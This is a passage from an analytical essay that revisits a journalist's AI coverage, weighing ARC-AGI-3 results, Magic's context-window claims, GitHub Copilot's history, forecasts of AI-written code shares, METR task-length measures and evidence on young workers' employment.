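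The standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* compared Astra's 62.7% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. It also admitted that TNW's launch story had used the 99.9% without explaining the difference. The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing models with people, because human players don't lose their train of thought after every move. On that setup, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical human on 96% of levels.

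OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). ARC Prize declined to say that it had. Its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life. It had also warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it can't fairly be accused of inventing an excuse afterwards. But in 2024 the contest's own publicity, which Mind Matters quoted, had called the original ARC "the only formal benchmark of AGI", so people understandably expected a high score to settle the matter.

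Both sides of the scaling dispute could find support in Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of work on pre-training (the next-word prediction stage) and on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of relying on LLMs alone, pointed to the compact, code-like notes in which Astra recorded the objects and rules of each game. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called this "extraordinarily vindicating", since he had argued for years that AI needed explicit models of the world. He accepted that the system was impressive but denied that it was proof of AGI. Still, Astra came from the line of research that Houser's headline called a dead end, and that description is hard to defend now, even for someone who thinks LLMs needed new ideas along the way.

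Chollet has shortened his forecasts. A commenter in kibae's Hacker News thread *GPT-6 Astra* quoted him as saying that he had expected ARC-AGI-3 to last about a year, but that progress had been about twice as fast. In 2025 he had already cut his estimate of the time until AGI from about ten years to about five. That would put its arrival around 2030, the year of Houser's opening scene.

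## How did she report on AI that writes software and works as an agent?

Chollet's puzzles tested whether AI could learn something new, while software companies had the more practical question of whether it could do a programmer's job. Houser wrote about AI and programming jobs in February 2024, six months before the Chollet article, and at greater length in 2025. The 2025 article is the easiest of her AI pieces to check because its forecasts have numbers and dates, and some of the dates have passed.

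### Magic's "superhuman software engineer"

"AI startup Magic is building a 'superhuman software engineer'" covered a San Francisco company that Eric Steinberger and Sebastian De Ro had founded in 2022. According to McKay, in *Magic AI Secures $117 Million to Build an AI Software Engineer*, they wanted to build an AI that would work as a colleague, not just assist like a "copilot". They also thought it could lead to AGI. Magic was still in stealth mode and had shown few public demos, so outsiders had little to test.

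The story was about Magic's new funding. According to the subheading in Big Think's archive, Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the code-hosting site GitHub, invested $100 million. The full round was $117 million, led by the firm Friedman ran with Daniel Gross. Friedman knew coding tools well, but he now also owned part of the company. When there is no product to try, it is easy to rely on an investor's reputation instead of test results. The headline is more careful, since it puts "superhuman software engineer" in quotation marks and describes it as something Magic was still building.

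Magic's technical claim was about the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Its LTM-1 model could take in 5 million tokens, compared with 128,000 for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. A model with a window that large could read a company's entire codebase before changing any of it. But McKay noted that Google had just announced a model with a window of 1 million tokens and had tested up to 10 million.

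In August 2024, Magic's *100M Token Context Windows* introduced a model that could take in 100 million tokens, or about 10 million lines of code. The company tested the design by filling the window with pairs of random strings and asking the model to follow a chain from one string to the next. Because the strings were random, the model had to retrieve them rather than guess from their meaning. At full length, it got 85% to 95% right. The test measured memory rather than programming, and Magic admitted that the coding abilities of its small prototype were "not good enough yet". Investors had still put in another $320 million, bringing the total to $515 million for a company of 23 people.

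Two years later, Magic was still working on training methods. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the company recalled that its early attempts to train larger models "kept blowing up". It had since matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the computing power. But the comparison measured only how well the models predicted unseen text and code, and "superhuman coding agents" remained a goal. Houser was right to cover coding agents, but other companies built them before Magic did.

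### From cracking an egg to baking a cake

GitHub was one of those companies. In "Has AI made 'learn to code' obsolete?", Houser places its coding assistant, Copilot, at the end of a history that begins with ENIAC, the US Army computer of the 1940s. Mathematicians programmed ENIAC by setting switches and cables, and one calculation could take weeks. Typed languages, screens and personal computers came later. By the 2010s, programming tools could suggest the next bit of code based on the surrounding code.

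GitHub began experimenting with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and a year later released a preview of Copilot, which could write whole blocks of code. In 2023, GitHub added a chat feature so programmers could discuss the code in ordinary language. It added agent mode in February 2025. An AI agent is a system that takes a goal, divides it into steps and carries them out with little further instruction.

Houser compares the older way of working to asking a person to crack an egg, and agent mode to asking for a whole cake. This is one of her best explanations because it makes clear that the user now hands over the planning as well as the work. She also compares Copilot's ability to review and fix its own code to a baker tasting the batter and adding vanilla.

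Checking matters more than the comparison with a baker suggests. An agent works in a loop in which the model proposes a step, the software carries it out, and the result goes back into the model's input. If each step works 99% of the time and nothing catches the failures, a job of 100 steps succeeds only about 37% of the time ($0.99^{100}\approx0.37$). Tests can catch many of those failures, but a program can pass every test and still have a security hole that nobody thought to test for.

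### One interviewee

Houser interviewed only Thomas Dohmke, then chief executive of GitHub, which sold the product under discussion. She introduced him as "the creator of the most popular AI coding assistant in the world", so readers knew his position. But almost everyone else she cited had a similar interest. Two were Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott, the chief executive and chief technology officer of Microsoft, which owns GitHub. The remaining figures came from the heads of Google and Anthropic, which also sell AI models that write code.

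Dohmke said that in early trials GPT-3 "wasn't making mistakes" when asked for a short piece of Python or JavaScript. Houser did not challenge the claim. It is hard to believe, even for such short code, because GPT-4, a much stronger model, later failed some easy programming problems in OpenAI's own tests.

He mainly argued that programmers have always moved up an "abstraction ladder" and will do so again. He expected them to describe what they want in ordinary language, leave the easy problems to AI and take on harder ones. "We're not replacing ourselves; we're evolving," he said at the end of the article.

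Houser had already given two reasons to doubt Dohmke, in her own voice. Earlier generations of programmers had years or decades to retrain (some companies still used punch cards in the 1980s), while this change was faster and affected the whole process of making software. She also warned that AI was taking over work that usually went to beginners, which would make it harder to enter the field. This second objection is serious because people generally build up to hard problems by doing easier paid work first. Houser didn't print a reply to it from Dohmke, and may not have asked him for one.

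### The forecast of lost jobs

The only forecast in the article from outside the industry came from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which expected the number of computer programmers to fall by 10% between 2023 and 2033. Houser reported this correctly, but the forecast covers much less of the profession than most readers would assume. The predicted loss was just over 13,000 jobs, so the occupation had fewer than 140,000 people.

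The Bureau counts software developers separately. Roughly, developers design software, and programmers write code to someone else's design. The Bureau forecast that employment of developers and software testers would grow by about 17% over the same decade, or more than 300,000 jobs. Houser uses "programmers", "developers" and "software engineers" almost interchangeably, so her readers would reasonably take the 10% as a forecast for all of them. The Bureau had also predicted a decline in programmers before ChatGPT existed. Neither the 10% nor the 17% forecast is much evidence about the effect of coding agents, which were barely in use when the Bureau made them, but the larger forecast was for growth, the opposite of what her opening suggested.

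### Bugs, security and review

Houser's coding article includes nothing like the accuracy warnings she had noted in Microsoft's demos two years earlier. She does not discuss security flaws or code review, and she mentions errors in AI-written code mainly to say that Copilot can fix them.

Reviewing the code turned out to be a large part of the problem. On SWE-bench, a test that uses real bug reports, a model succeeds if its change passes the project's automated tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, rejected about half of the changes that had passed, either for poor quality or for breaking the project's conventions. By June 2026, Athow and Hale (2026) described verification and trust as major challenges for AI coding in *‘Never let the builder be its own reviewer’*. Their title is close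 to the opposite of Houser's remark about tasting the batter.

AI can do some of the reviewing too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes an automated reviewer that reads every proposed change to the company's code. A retrospective test found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website. Anthropic also expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it.

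### How much code does AI write?

Houser used the share of code written by AI as her main measure of progress. Dohmke told her that Copilot wrote about 25% of code in early previews, over 40% a year later, and all of it "for certain scenarios" by 2025. She also reported that AI wrote 25% of new code at Google in 2024 and 20–30% at Microsoft in April 2025.

These numbers probably aren't comparable. Google's was for new code. Nadella's was for code "written by software" in Microsoft's repositories and some projects, as TechSpot quoted him. Anthropic counts code merged into its codebase, and by that measure Claude's share was in the low single digits before February 2025. It is unlikely that Google was using AI several times as much as Anthropic, so the companies were probably counting different things.

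The low starting point makes the article's boldest forecast look even bolder. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. Houser's version of the quote is slightly condensed and omits his "I think". She also left out his next sentence, which was probably the most useful one for readers wondering whether to learn to code. In it, he said that programmers would still have to specify what the software should do and make the overall design decisions.

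He did not specify whose code he meant. Even if he meant only Anthropic's, he was wrong about the date. In October 2025 he said the prediction was "absolutely true" within the company, then qualified this to "on many teams". *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged code, and perhaps nearer 90% if single-use scripts were counted. Redwood also called on Anthropic to publish an official figure, which the company later did.

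| Company | Date | Share of code written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Before February 2025 | Low single digits |
| Anthropic | October 2025 | About 50% (Redwood's estimate) |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Over 80% |
| Google | October 2024 | 25% |
| Google | Late 2025 | 50% |
| Google | 2026 | 75% |

Fourteen months after the forecast, Anthropic gave its share only as "more than 80%", which doesn't rule out 90%, and a 2026 TechSpot headline put it above 90%. Boris Cherny, who created the company's coding agent, Claude Code, told Fortune in January 2026 that Claude had written every line of the 49 code changes he had submitted in two days. Amodei's date was too early, but by 2026 readers who had believed his forecast were closer to right than those who had dismissed it as hype.

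Scott's forecast that AI would write 95% of Microsoft's code by 2030 has a later deadline. Microsoft's progress is hard to follow because TechSpot was still using Nadella's old figure in 2026. If Microsoft is moving at roughly Google's pace, 95% by 2030 now looks cautious.

Even a correct forecast of this kind says little about how much faster the work goes. Suppose a programmer spends a share $t$ of the working day writing code, and AI takes over a share $f$ of that writing at no cost in time. The speed-up is

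$$\frac{1}{1-tf}$$

If writing code takes 40% of a programmer's day and AI does 90% of that writing, the programmer becomes about 1.6 times as fast, not ten times. Checking the AI's code would reduce the gain, while agents that also test and debug would increase it by taking over more of the day's work. Redwood guessed that the speed-up would be less than twofold if AI wrote 90% of the code. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

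### Longer tasks

The length of the jobs agents can finish is a better measure of what they can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses this measure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. In March 2025, the month of Amodei's forecast, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of about an hour and a half. A year later Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks, according to Anthropic. The horizon had been doubling roughly every four months, or increasing eightfold per year. METR then added longer tasks to its tests, and in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress was still fast but harder to measure.

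This complicates Dohmke's argument. He assumed that AI would take the easy problems and leave people the "bigger, more complex challenges", but agents have quickly been taking on harder problems too. Houser's imagined 2027, in which one person builds a complex website in a week, no longer seems far-fetched.

The gains are clearest on tasks whose answers software can check, and a 50% success rate is far too low for unsupervised work. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, a task that depends on judgment, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So Dohmke may still be right about the narrower work of deciding what is worth building and whether the result is any good.

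### Young workers

Houser's warning about beginners has held up better than his optimism, although the evidence covers many occupations besides programming. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace ($0.89/1.10\approx0.81$). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. The gap among young workers came mostly from fewer being hired, rather than from more losing their jobs.

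It is less clear that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks after adjusting for education, some of the differences began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller effect. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the AI explanation "flawed" in response to an earlier version of the research. Higher interest rates are another possible cause because they discourage hiring, but the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. The gap also remains when computer occupations are left out, so a slump in the technology industry can't fully explain it.

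The declines were concentrated in jobs where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them. Young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and manuals, while experienced workers gained in those that rely on knowledge gained through practice. If the same is true of programming, Dohmke's harder problems will go mainly to experienced programmers, and beginners will have fewer chances to gain experience.
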